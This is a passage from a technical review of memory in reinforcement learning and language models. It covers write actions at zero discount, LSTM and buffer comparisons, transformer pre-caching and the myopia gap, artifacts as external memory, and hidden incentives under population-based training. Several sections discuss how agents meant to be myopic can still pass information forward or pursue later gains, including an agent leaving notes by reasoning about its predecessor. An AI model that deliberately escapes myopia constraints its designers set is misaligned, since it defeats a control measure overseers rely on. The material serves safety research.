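|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 corridor of length 10 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 corridors of length 10 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 3 corridors of random length up to 10 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 corridors of random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LSTM did well throughout. FFM replaced old cues when all corridors had the same length but not when the lengths varied. The transformer scored 0.16 with three corridors, close to the 0.125 expected from guessing.

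Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its gates. At each step, an LSTM computes its new cell state as

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is the new content, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the forget gate $f_t$ and input gate $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. With $f_t = 1$ and $i_t = 0$, the old content stays, and with the values reversed, the new content replaces it. The gates thus do gradually what the push and skip actions of an Ok buffer do all at once, and because they are continuous, training can adjust them by gradients. In further tests, a recurrent network without gates did worse than a GRU, which has two gates, and the GRU handled new corridor lengths less well than the LSTM.

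The success rates are less precise than they look. Shchendrigin and colleagues report means over ten runs with standard errors as high as 0.31, but the standard error of ten success rates between 0 and 1 can't exceed about 0.17. Either some means cover fewer than ten runs, or the reported errors are a different statistic. The LSTM's lead with random corridor lengths is too large for this to matter, but its lead over FFM in the second row of the table could be due to chance.

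The LSTM did not perform best on every task. In a grid world with a single coloured cube to find, it succeeded in 52% of episodes, while the transformer and both structured memories always succeeded. Every agent failed completely with three cubes that could jump to new places, a task that requires the agent to update one part of its memory while keeping the rest.

An agent with a one-slot Ok buffer could solve the Endless T-Maze perfectly by pushing at the start of each corridor and skipping everywhere else. This policy works for any number of corridors of any length. The study has no such agent, so it is unknown whether PPO would find this policy as reliably as it trained the LSTM.

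### Credit spread over irrelevant history

An agent can also remember too much. In the fully observable POPGym Arcade games, the current frame contains everything that matters, so earlier frames should have no influence on the agent's value estimates. Wang and colleagues measured the influence of the frame at step $t$ on the estimates at step $n$ by its share of the total gradient:

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat s_n, a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(\hat s_n, a) \rVert_1},$$

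where $\hat s_n$ is the memory's output and $Q$ the estimated action value. Frames from the first two thirds of an episode had a substantial influence in every game and with every architecture, even though the agent could have bypassed its memory. Wang and colleagues call this *value smearing*.

Recurrent memory makes agents fragile. When Wang and colleagues added noise to a single past frame, the agent's later value estimates and preferred actions changed, in some cases long afterwards. Shuffling the first few frames had similar effects. A recurrent state mixes old and new information, so an unusual observation can stay in it indefinitely.

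These agents had no write actions either. A buffer limits the problem in one respect, because an observation that the agent doesn't store, or later discards, drops out of its input. But a strange frame could still cause a bad write that pushes out the cue, and the effect would last just as long. A value estimate can also depend on an irrelevant observation while that observation is in the buffer. Testing a buffer with the same noisy frames would show which effect is larger.

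### When each kind does better

If the relevant information is always recent, as in Pong, a fixed window is enough, and the agent doesn't need to learn what to store. Learning what to store helps when the agent needs a few exact observations after a long or unpredictable delay. The Hallway and MiniGrid results support using buffers rather than an LSTM for such tasks, and Adaptive Stacking shows that a learned rule for discarding observations can still work when delays are far longer than in training. Both results depend on the memory storing real observations, since agents that had to invent their own encoding learned much less reliably.

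Recurrent policies are the safer choice when the agent has to combine many observations, for instance into a running average, because no small set of raw observations contains the answer. Results on the Endless T-Maze suggest that they also suit tasks where information goes out of date often and at irregular times. This evidence is less direct than the evidence for buffers, because it comes from what each memory can represent and from studies without write actions. Buffers did better in a head-to-head comparison, but it dates from 2020 and tested only one recurrent architecture. A trained LRU can now recall a cue after 512 steps, and it might not fail in the Hallway tasks as the LSTM did.

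## What does an agent write when only immediate reward counts?

If $\gamma = 0$ and the agent writes in the same step as it acts, every write has the same value, so training doesn't favor any of them. A recurrent policy trained on the same immediate rewards can still learn what to store, because gradients pass back through its hidden state to earlier steps. Since the two kinds of policy can behave identically, the difference must come from how they learn.

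### Why all writes tie

The tie is a derivation from the definitions of Toro Icarte and colleagues, not an experimental finding. In their memory-augmented environment, the reward and the next state of the world depend on the world action $a$ but not on the write $w$. At $\gamma = 0$, an action's value is simply the immediate reward it can expect. If $r(s,a)$ is that reward in state $s$, then for an agent that sees observation $o$ and memory contents $m$,

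$$q_\pi(\langle o,m\rangle, \langle a,w\rangle) = \sum_s P_\pi(s \mid o,m)\, r(s,a).$$

The write $w$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so all writes have the same value and the agent can't learn which one to choose. The memory contents $m$ do appear, so if they happen to carry information about the hidden state, the agent can learn to choose different world actions for different contents.

What the agent ends up writing depends on details of the learning method. In Q-learning, every write has the same target, so the tie-breaking rule decides. In a policy-gradient method that draws the write from its own distribution $\nu$, the average update to that distribution is zero:

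$$r(s,a) \sum_w \nu(w)\, \nabla \log \nu(w) = r(s,a)\, \nabla \sum_w \nu(w) = 0 .$$

Individual updates to the write probabilities are not zero, so the probabilities drift at random. If the policy instead keeps one score for each pair of world action and write, reinforcing a good world action most strengthens whichever of its pairs were already most likely, so an accidental preference for one write can grow. Neither effect depends on whether the write will be useful later.

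The tie disappears when a write takes its own step. That step gives no reward, so the agent avoids writing whenever a world action would give any positive reward immediately. If the best world action gives zero reward, writing and acting tie again, and if every world action gives negative reward, the agent prefers to write forever. Peshkin and colleagues propose not discounting write steps, but at $\gamma = 0$ this only restores the tie. Writing then has the same value as acting one step later with the same observation and no new information, which can't exceed the value of acting at once.

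### Matching a cue after it has gone

The earlier example of the red and green light is a *delayed matching task*. The agent sees one of two cues, which we call 0 and 1, and writes one bit to memory. It gets no reward at this step. At the next step, only the bit is left, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the cue.

A fixed writing rule assigns a bit to each cue, so there are four possible rules. The last two columns give the values for an agent that has learned to read the bit as well as the rule allows.

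| Rule | Bit after cue 0 | Bit after cue 1 | Reward at next step | Value at cue step, $\gamma = 0$ | Value at cue step, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reverse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Copying and reversing are equally informative. If an untrained agent is equally likely to have any of the four rules, its average reward is 0.75. Training at $\gamma = 0$ does not change this average. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an informative rule is worth 0.45 more than a constant one, so training favors writing informatively.

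The figure of 0.75 assumes that the untrained rule is fixed. An agent that writes 0 or 1 at random each time, with equal probability, stores no information about the cue and earns 0.5. In general, if the agent writes 1 with probability $p_0$ after cue 0 and $p_1$ after cue 1, the best reader names the cue correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 |p_1 - p_0|$. At $\gamma = 0$, nothing systematically pushes $p_0$ and $p_1$ apart. Lucky initialization can help in larger systems too. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a maze in which the agent must remember one bit for 280 steps, and suggests that large random memories may already contain a useful configuration. Even so, only one of the architectures compared learned the maze consistently.

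### The same rewards with a recurrent policy

Now give the matching task to a recurrent policy with hidden state $z_t = f_\theta(z_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. With $\gamma = 0$, each reward strengthens only the action of the same step, and the policy-gradient update is

$$\sum_t r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid z_t).$$

But $z_t$ depends on $\theta$ through every earlier update of the hidden state. If the cue appears at step 0 and the agent names it at step 1, the gradient includes the term

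$$r_1\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid z_1)}{\partial z_1}\, \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_0}\, \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial \theta}.$$

This term adjusts how the network stores the cue at step 0 according to the reward at step 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ doesn't appear in it, because $\gamma$ limits which rewards strengthen an action, not how far a gradient travels back through the hidden state.

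A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let the cue $c$ be $-1$ or $+1$. The network stores $z = uc$ and then answers $+1$ with probability $\sigma(kz)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. For either cue, it is right with probability $\sigma(ku)$, and the slopes of this probability are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\sigma(ku) = k\,\sigma'(ku), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial k}\sigma(ku) = u\,\sigma'(ku).$$

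Suppose the network starts with $u = 0$ and $k = 0.5$, so it stores nothing and guesses. The slope for the storage weight $u$ is 0.125, so training increases $u$, and the reading weight $k$ also grows once $u$ is positive. If the designer cuts the gradient at $z$, $u$ never changes, the slope for $k$ stays at zero, and the network keeps guessing. If $u$ had started slightly above zero, $k$ could have amplified its effect, but the storage would again have come from a lucky start rather than from learning.

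The recurrent policy still gets no signal to change the world for later gain. Suppose that at the cue step the agent can press a button that gives a reward of $-0.1$ and doubles the later reward for naming the cue. If the agent remembers the cue, pressing raises its total reward from 1 to 1.9. At $\gamma = 0$, however, only the $-0.1$ affects the probability of pressing, so the agent learns not to press. No gradient passes from the later reward to the button press, because the press is an action in the world and not a calculation inside the network.

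| Training | Learns to store the cue | Learns to press the button |
|---|---|---|
| Write actions, $\gamma = 0$ | no | no |
| Recurrent, $\gamma = 0$, gradient through the hidden state | yes | no |
| Recurrent, $\gamma = 0$, gradient cut | no | no |
| Write actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ | yes | yes |

The second row also covers an external memory of real numbers if the learner passes gradients through the writes. The classification depends on whether later errors can adjust the calculation that filled the memory, not on where the designer puts the memory.

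Language models are in a similar position to the agent in the second row, according to janus's (2023) forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. Their training improves accuracy over a whole sequence, not only at the next token (a word or part of a word). But it doesn't account for the consequences of their outputs, because the text they learn from doesn't depend on what they produce. janus adds that this stops being true when models train on AI-generated text.

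### Remembering a cue and going to look for one

Experiments show a similar split between storing information and acting to get it, although the agents don't use $\gamma = 0$. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines a task's *credit assignment length* as the number of steps of reward the agent must count for the best action to earn strictly more than any other. It compares this with memory length, or how far back the agent must remember.

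Their Passive T-Maze resembles the T-maze described earlier, but the agent gets a small penalty as soon as it falls behind in the corridor. The credit assignment length is therefore 1, although the memory length is the whole episode. In the Active T-Maze, the agent has to take one step in the wrong direction to find out where the goal is, and that step is rewarded only at the end. A transformer solved passive mazes with memory lengths of up to 1,500 steps, while an LSTM began to fail at 250. In active mazes, both failed at 250. Poor memory can't explain the transformer's failure in the active maze, since it had remembered the goal for six times as long in the passive one.

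If the agent had to store the goal with a write action, the Passive T-Maze's credit assignment length would rise from 1 to the length of the episode, because a wrong write at the first step wouldn't reduce the reward until the junction. The passive maze would then be a learning problem similar to the active one.

In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) found that an agent with $\gamma = 0.96$ could recall a coloured square after a 30-second (450-step) distraction and earn 10 points for picking the matching one. At that discount factor, a reward 25 steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. If storing the colour had been a write action, the 10 points would have been worth about a ten-millionth of a point when the agent took it. The agent didn't need that incentive because it automatically saved its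 internal state at every step, and also training it to reconstruct its observations helped make the saved states useful. When the agent had to search for the square first, it needed a discount factor much closer to 1.

### When later reward gets in anyway

Setting $\gamma = 0$ does not guarantee the tie, because another part of training may respond to later reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a repeated game in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gives more immediate reward, but cooperating increases reward in the next round. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ should always defect, and some standard learners did. Q-learning sometimes failed the test, and so did learners under population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of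 the best 20%.

In the matching task, that kind of selection would favour informative writing, even though no single learner discovers what to write. Suppose half of the learners start with an informative rule, which earns them 1 per episode instead of 0.5. If the rules stay fixed between rounds and the scores are accurate, their share rises to 70%, then 90%, then 100%.

The Q-learning result probably has a different cause. The derivation of the tie assumes a fixed policy, whereas a learner's value estimates change as it plays and carry information from one step to the next. An agent that has recently cooperated may cooperate again, so cooperation coincides with high rewards even though it doesn't raise the reward in the same round. Krueger and Leike's team prevented failures in the test with *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that they don't collect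 the benefits of their own earlier moves, but it did not work well in their simulation of a content recommender.

### When a costly write pays

So far, writing in parallel has been free. Suppose instead that a write costs $c$ now, for example because it uses energy or distracts the agent from something that pays, and that it raises the reward by $g$ after $n$ steps. The write pays if

$$\gamma^n g > c .$$

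At $\gamma = 0$, an agent that is penalized for writing, however slightly, learns not to write at all. An immediate bonus for writing would have the opposite effect. For instance, the extra reward that Alper Demir gives for storing rare observations would encourage writing even at $\gamma = 0$, because it arrives in the same step as the write.

In the matching task, knowing the cue instead of guessing is worth $g = 0.5$. With a longer delay before the agent has to name the cue, the highest cost worth paying is:

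| $\gamma$ | $\gamma^{10}$ | Highest cost, 10 steps | $\gamma^{20}$ | Highest cost, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.174 | 0.122 | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.452 | 0.818 | 0.409 |

Solving the inequality for the delay shows that a write is worthwhile when $n < \ln(g/c)/\ln(1/\gamma)$. For a write that reduces reward by 0.1, the longest worthwhile delay is 15 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 160 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

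An agent that has to keep rewriting its bit, as the cart does, may incur the penalty $c$ at every step of the delay. The total discounted penalty is then $c(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest penalty per write at which writing is still worthwhile falls to about 0.027 for a delay of 10 steps and 0.007 for 20.

If writing only uses up a step, the delay before the reward no longer affects whether the agent should write. Suppose the cue stays visible while the agent writes, so that writing just postpones the reward by one step. The agent then gets $\gamma^{n+1}$ for naming the cue correctly, compared with $0.5\,\gamma^n$ for guessing without having written. Writing gives the higher return whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5, whatever the value of $n$.

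### Cutting the gradient in a transformer

A transformer language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, and later positions can read the hidden states of earlier ones. Each prediction has its own loss, much like an immediate reward. Ordinary training also passes the errors at later positions back to earlier hidden states, as in the recurrent policy at $\gamma = 0$. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured what happens without this backward signal. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, the full gradient is

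$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

Their *myopic training* drops every term with $j > i$. Later positions still learn to read earlier hidden states, but their errors no longer influence what those states contain. The write-action agent at $\gamma = 0$ likewise learns to read but not to write.

A model may store useful information for either of two reasons. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if the result is irrelevant to the current prediction. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, whatever helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the best model that satisfies the myopic condition and the best model overall. A small gap supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

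Wu and colleagues first built a task that leaves no breadcrumbs. At each position, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$. Its target is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n .$$

The sine of $10x_n$ is useless at position $n$ but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can compute and store it in the first layer, then add up the stored values at later positions in the second. Without stored values, the second layer would have to compute ten sines at once.

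| Loss after | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The losses in the table are divided by $p$, and a model that always outputs zero gets 1.26. Myopic training therefore achieved little or nothing. Wu and colleagues recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the ordinary model's first layer with a simple linear fit, which confirms that the model was pre-caching. It pre-cached even at $p = 0.01$, when there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine.

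The gap between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens and got a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not read earlier positions got 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, mostly because of breadcrumbs. They also trained a model that used the ordinary model's stored states but was trained only to improve its own current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02.

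An agent that writes bits can rely less on breadcrumbs than a transformer can. A transformer's hidden state already helps with the current prediction, but a bit in external memory has no use in the step when the agent writes it. The synthetic task is therefore a closer parallel to the matching task than GPT-2 is, and GPT-2's small gap is not a good reason to expect write actions to train well at $\gamma = 0$.

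Wu and colleagues tested the models on multiplication, padding the factors with zeros, which are trivial to predict. With five-digit factors padded to ten digits, the ordinary model got 99% of the products right. The myopic model got 5%, down from 39% with no extra padding. The ordinary model could use the padding positions to prepare its answer, but myopic training didn't reward doing so.

### Does pre-caching grow with scale?

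Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the myopia gap increased with size from 70 million parameters upwards. But all of these models started from ordinary checkpoints, so the myopic versions began with weights that pre-caching had already shaped. The experiment shows what larger models lose when the signal stops, which may differ from what they would lose if they never had it.

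Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* by looking inside trained models. In the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were better at simple planning tasks. Models that planned had an internal feature for a coming word, such as "accountant", that made them write "an" instead of "a" before it. But even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

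The gap between ordinary and myopic training depends on more than model size. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap about six times as large as GPT-2's. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because the data differ and Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient slightly later in the calculation. Their cut also stops later errors from training the weights that convert earlier hidden states into a readable form, so their myopic models lost part of the training signal for reading as well. The myopic models still encoded simple grammar, since Rofin and colleagues could extract parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model.

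They also devised a task that myopic training could not solve at all. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first. A two-layer model has to mark each position that comes right after an "A", although the mark doesn't help predict the next random token. In the matching task, too, the cue is useless when it appears but essential later.

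Rofin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, a trained language model with 2 billion parameters, features that mainly affect later predictions contributed less to a simple read-out of future tokens than features that mainly affect the next prediction. They take this as support for breadcrumbs, since it means that predicting a model's future tokens from its hidden state is only weak evidence of pre-caching. The finding is compatible with a growing myopia gap, because a model may prepare intermediate results for later use without representing the later tokens.

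If one hidden state has to serve both the current prediction and later ones, the two jobs may interfere with each other. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, separated them by adding an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra position and keeps only the original one as long-term memory. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. The separated model also beat a control that used the extra position for both jobs, by about 0.02 at every size, so the part of the gain that grew with scale seems to come from the extra computation rather than the separation. Wu and colleagues had similarly estimated that preparing for later tokens raises GPT-2's loss on the current prediction by about 0.02, though on different data and with a different method.

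## Can memory serve later steps when nothing rewards writing it?

Yes, this can happen in two ways. An action that is rewarded immediately can leave a trace that the agent reads later, and a process that selects whole policies can favour agents whose writes happen to be useful.

### A rewarded action that leaves a trace

Suppose the task with the red and green light has no memory bit, and the agent instead presses a red or a green button at the cue step. The button stays down, and the agent gets an immediate reward of 0.1 if it matches the light. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent learns to press the matching button because of this reward. At the next step it sees which button is down, so it can learn to name the colour correctly every time. The writes in the previous section all tied because they had no effect on immediate reward. Here the choice of button does affect immediate reward, and the record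 of the cue is a by-product, like the breadcrumbs in a language model.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a formal account of such traces. They call an observation $o$ an *artifact* of a different observation $o'$ if seeing $o$ guarantees that the agent saw $o'$ earlier:

$$O_t = o \;\Longrightarrow\; O_{t'} = o' \ \text{ for some } t' < t .$$

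In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees a folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before, so the fold is an artifact of the unfolded page.

They prove that an artifact makes part of the history redundant. Let $H$ be a history with $m$ observations, including an artifact and the observation it points to, and let $H'$ be the same history without that earlier observation. Write $I(X;Y)$ for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. By the chain rule,

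$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t'} \mid H') .$$

The artifact in $H'$ already determines $O_{t'}$, so the last term is zero and the shorter history predicts the next observation equally well. If several artifacts point to different observations, Alice could drop one entry for each.

The proof assumes that the artifact also determines when the earlier observation occurred, which the definition doesn't require. A folded page might not show how long ago Alice stopped reading. The result still holds in her example if the rest of her record is complete and contains no other unfolded page, because the missing entry must then be the unfolded page.

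The definition of an artifact is both too strict and too loose to pick out useful memory. An agent that presses the wrong button 5% of the time leaves a trace that is right 95% of the time. That trace is a good memory, but it isn't an artifact because the definition requires certainty. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may see this requirement as a limitation. On the cart's track, "loading end" is an artifact of "middle" because the cart has to cross the middle to get there, but the cart doesn't need to know that it crossed the middle.

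### Measuring memory by what the agent can do without

A second definition covers whether artifacts are useful. An agent's capacity is its number of learnable weights. An agent in an environment with artifacts *externalises memory* if it performs better than every agent of the same design and equal or smaller capacity does in a copy of the environment without the artifacts. The experiments check a related condition, that a smaller agent with the artifact does at least as well as a larger one without it. Martin's (2026) talk, also called *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, combined the two conditions into a revised definition.

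The agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Each cell showed a fixed pattern of 8 by 8 black and white pixels, and the agents observed their own cell and its eight neighbours. They could move in four directions and had no write actions. Martin and colleagues trained linear Q-learners with 16 to 576 weights per action and deep Q-networks (DQN) with two or three layers of 4 to 32 units, using 30 random seeds for each size. The table gives the linear agents' average total reward, which is the average number of times they reached the goal.

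| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
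| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

### Paths drawn by the experimenter

In the first experiment, an agent with 16 weights and a visible shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per action, the difference between the two sizes. The scores suggest that 48 is closer to a minimum, because an agent without a path needed between 64 and 256 weights to match the 16-weight agent's score of 6,467.

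Part of the gain comes from better visibility. The smaller linear agents also saw less of the image, and the one with 16 weights saw only the central 4 by 4 pixels. With 10% of pixels black, about 31 of the 169 cells would look blank to it. The networks, which saw the whole image at every size, gained less. In a network with three layers of 16 units, the path raised the score from 3,658 to 4,313. A network twice as wide scored 4,179 without the path, but the difference between 4,313 and 4,179 is smaller than its standard error.

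The second experiment tried landmarks and worse paths. With linear agents, all four kinds of mark passed the test for at least one pair of sizes, but with networks the misleading path never passed. An agent with 256 weights and a random path scored 8,292, while one with 400 weights and no path scored 6,434, so the agents weren't just following the path to the goal. Landmarks also passed, though they don't record anything that anyone did, so the test detects any feature that makes the task easier for a small agent, whether or not it works as a memory. In both experiments the marks were in place before learning began, so the agent could read them but never wrote any.

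### Trails the agent leaves itself

The agent wrote only in the third experiment. Each move drew up to eight pixels along the agent's route, and random erasure removed old ones. With the published settings, a pixel lasted about 144 steps on average, long enough for the 256-weight agent to travel to the goal more than five times. Martin and colleagues used only linear agents in this experiment because their DQN, which trains on stored past experience, could not learn while the scenery kept changing.

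The trail raised the average score at every size, but the improvement passed the test at the 5% level only for agents with 256 weights. That result depends on comparing them with 400-weight agents that had no path, which happened to score lower than 256-weight agents that had no path. Compared with agents of the same size without a trail, the 256-weight agents with a trail led by 757, or about 1.4 standard errors. Martin later described the definition as "approximately satisfied in a few cases". The evidence for memory that agents write themselves is therefore much weaker than the evidence for paths that somebody else drew.

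Martin and colleagues call the effect unintentional because the agents had no objective to leave or follow a trail. The discount factor was 0.95, so training took later rewards into account. But the return stopped when the agent reached the goal, so it did not include any help the trail gave on the next trip. On a long trip, the agent could also cross its own trail before reaching the goal, and the return did include that benefit.

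So taking away an agent's write actions does not make the system memoryless. If its ordinary actions change what it will see later, they can still pass information forward, even with $\gamma = 0$, as in the button example. To prevent this, the designer would also have to erase the traces those actions leave or hide them from the agent.

### Selecting whole policies

Leaving a useful trace may also cost something now. The game that Krueger and colleagues used, in which an agent plays against its own previous move, has this structure:

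| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating is like a costly write: it lowers the reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, which is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Now compare whole policies. An agent that always cooperates with probability $c$ earns on average

$$c - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)$$

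per step. This increases with $c$, from −0.5 for constant defection to 0 for constant cooperation. A method that adjusts single moves by their immediate reward pushes $c$ down, while a method that compares the scores of settled policies pushes it up.

Krueger and colleagues trained each learner with a policy gradient at $\gamma = 0$. The learners almost never ended up cooperating without selection, but they often did with population-based training, and more so with larger populations (up to 1,000 learners) and shorter intervals between rounds of selection. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals give selection more chances to copy it.

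Cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every step and used only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the same correlation between successive moves that can mislead Q-learning. They illustrate it with five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5 and the others 0, so the method copies it onto a second learner. At the next step the original defector gets −0.5, while the copy still benefits because the learner it replaced had cooperated. If we continue the example, both get −0.5 one step later, and the method starts to replace them with cooperators.

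A longer time horizon can have the same effect. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second policy gradient that maximized total reward over an interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. It was least effective with ten learners and selection after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

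The effect also appeared outside games, in a simulated news recommender with 20 learners. Selecting for accuracy made the system more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built this drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can speed up the drift, but doesn't measure how strong it is on real platforms.

### Q-learning without selection

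Q-learning at $\gamma = 0$ cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, without any selection. Krueger and colleagues had set the first state to "cooperated" and given the learner one made-up memory of defecting and receiving −0.5. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect.

In the runs that cooperated, the learner's estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07, so it did not settle on cooperation as the better move. This pattern persisted for 50,000 steps. The learner picked its preferred move 95% of the time. If it kept cooperating at that rate, its estimates would approach 0.45 for defecting and −0.05 for cooperating, and it would switch to defecting. But after the first step of defecting, it would mostly earn −0.5 per step, which would lower the estimate for defecting again.

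This fits a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) on environments where rewards can depend on the policy itself. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they showed that learners that rely on action values cannot converge to a non-ratifiable policy, which is one under which some other action has a higher value. Constant cooperation is non-ratifiable because an agent that has just cooperated gains by defecting.

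An agent that reasons about itself could exploit the same correlation deliberately. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode may still not press it, if it takes its own restraint as evidence that its predecessor showed restraint too. By similar reasoning, it might write a useful note because doing so suggests that its predecessor wrote one for it. Another post, *Non-myopia stories*, points out that training on short-term reward works against such reasoning when it lowers that reward. Training at $\gamma = 0$ would therefore not discourage writing a note that does not lower immediate reward.

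### Selection by engineers

*Non-myopia stories* also suggests that engineers select policies when they tune training settings and keep the best result, though it leaves open whether this selection is strong enough to matter. In the matching task with one bit and two cues, half of the fixed writing rules are informative. If an engineer trains five agents at $\gamma = 0$, each with a random fixed rule, there is a 97% chance that at least one writes informatively, and choosing the agent with the highest total reward will find it. With eight cues and three bits, only 0.24% of the rules give every cue its own code, so the engineer would need about 290 agents for an even chance of getting one. Picking the best of a few runs can therefore find a simple code but not a complicated one, unless selection continues for many rounds and builds on partial successes.

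Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, wrote code to replicate parts of the game experiment. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by a member of the original team, proposes fine-tuning a language model on the game with $\gamma = 0$ and checking whether it cooperates. The result could be hard to interpret. A model might cooperate because it imitates far-sighted characters from its training text, or defect because it has read about the test.

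### Incidental traces and deliberate ones

One can object that an agent whose actions happen to leave useful traces need not have any tendency to influence later steps, and that a designer who wants a myopic agent may worry only about that tendency. Krueger and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than chance. They note that behaviour with a hidden incentive can still occur incidentally.

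The difference is testable. Keep the immediate rewards the same, change only whether the trace is of any use later, and train the agent again. An incidental trace stays the same, because the agent never left it for its later use. In the button task, suppose the red button now pays 0.1 whatever the light shows, so that recording a green light means giving up 0.1. The last two columns show which button is best for each agent if it makes the best use of what it sees at the next step:

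| Button that pays 0.1 | Button stays down | Best at $\gamma = 0$ | Best at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| matching | yes | matching | matching |
| red | yes | red | matching |
| red | no | red | red |

With the original rewards, both agents press the matching button, so their behavior doesn't show why they press it. When only red is rewarded, the agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ still records the light if the button stays down, because the expected return is 0.95 with recording and 0.55 without it. If the button doesn't stay down, recording lowers the expected return from 0.55 to 0.50, so the agent stops. The agent with $\gamma = 0$ presses red in both cases.

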